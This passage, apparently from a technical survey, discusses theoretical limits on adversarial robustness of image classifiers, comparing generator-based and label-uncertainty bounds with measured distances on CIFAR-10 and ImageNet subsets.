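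The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a generator with 100 latent numbers. Each entry is the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent vector or an image. Both networks are Wide ResNets.

| Where the change is made | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
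| Image, staying among images the generator can produce | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Image, any change | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

In the latent space, the limit is about five times the measured distances. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the limit is calculated as if every label's region were a half-space, and ten half-spaces cannot fill a space without overlapping. For images that the generator can produce, the gap grows to a factor of 12 to 17. This limit is based on the places where the generator stretches distances most, so it is probably too high. When the change to the image is unrestricted, the gap is a factor of 50 for the adversarially trained network and 500 for the ordinary one.

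*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* again accounts for test error and uses a separate generator for each class. Its networks were also trained on generated images, so the limit and the measurements refer to the same distribution. On small generated images of ten ImageNet classes, the limit on accuracy under attack at a Euclidean distance of 2 was 81.8% for any classifier with at least 15% test error, while the best trained network achieved 49.1%. At a distance of 3, the limit fell only to 80.0%, while the best network's accuracy fell to 27.8%. The researchers used sampling to estimate how much the generators stretch distances, which tends to produce an underestimate. A larger value would raise the limit and widen the gap between the limit and the networks' measured accuracy.

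The networks came much closer to the limit when the attack was restricted to images that the generators could produce. Most of the successful attacks therefore used images outside the data distribution. Test error does not measure errors on those images, because they never appear in a random test sample.

### Taking the labels into account

All the searches based on test error allow the errors to be anywhere, including places where no reasonably accurate classifier would make them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each label. The best error set is a half-space on the side of one cluster farthest from the other. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, whereas a trained classifier tends to make its errors between the clusters.

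The difference can be large. If the cluster centres are six standard deviations apart and the classifier has 1% error, the best half-space is on average about 5.1 standard deviations from an input. If the classifier instead puts its boundary slightly too close to one cluster, its errors form a strip between the clusters, and the average distance is about 2.5, even though both boundaries are flat and the test error is the same.

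To exclude unrealistic error sets, Zhang and Evans used labels that many people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored an image's uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image officially labelled "cat" that 70% of people call a cat and 25% call a dog scores 0.55. The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher average scores than random sets of images, so they required the hypothetical error set to have a similarly high average.

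This requirement considerably lowered the estimated limit on robustness, both for per-pixel attacks of 8/255 and for Euclidean attacks of length 0.5. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability of robustly trained networks than the geometry of the distribution does. But they took the required score from the errors of existing networks, so the reduced limit applies to classifiers that tend to misclassify the same images. A classifier that made its few errors on unambiguous images could exceed that limit.

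### Near one limit and far from the other

Networks can come close to the isoperimetric bound for noisy copies, as in Ford and colleagues' experiments, and still be far from the bound based on test error, because the two bounds depend on different distributions.

Added noise has the same spread in every direction, so a flat boundary reaches the noise-based bound whatever its orientation. The data-based limit depends on the direction in which the images vary most. Suppose a dataset is Gaussian with standard deviation 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and a classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the narrow direction, 0.23 from the centre of the data. Its test error is 1% and its typical adversarial distance is 0.23. A flat boundary perpendicular to the wide direction would give the same error at a distance of 7.0, so the classifier reaches only 3% of the data-based limit. If we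 add noise with σ = 0.1 to an image at the centre, 1% of the noisy copies are errors and the median copy is 0.23 from the boundary, which equals the noise-based bound.

Noise also moves images to points where no data lie. For example, if all the images lie on a flat sheet and a classifier is wrong about everything more than 0.1 above it, the test error is zero and so puts no limit on the distance, yet every image is 0.1 from an error. Noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error 16% of the time, and the isoperimetric bound for that error rate is also 0.1.

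Training can increase the adversarial distance without lowering the test error. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, the adversarially trained network had ten times the adversarial distance of the ordinary network, but its test error was higher, at 16.0% compared with 3.9%. On the spheres, networks were already close to the largest distance possible for their error rates, so a large increase in distance would have required far fewer errors. On photographs, the data-based limit allows much larger distances at the same error rate, although the noise-based bound still applies to every noisy copy of an image.
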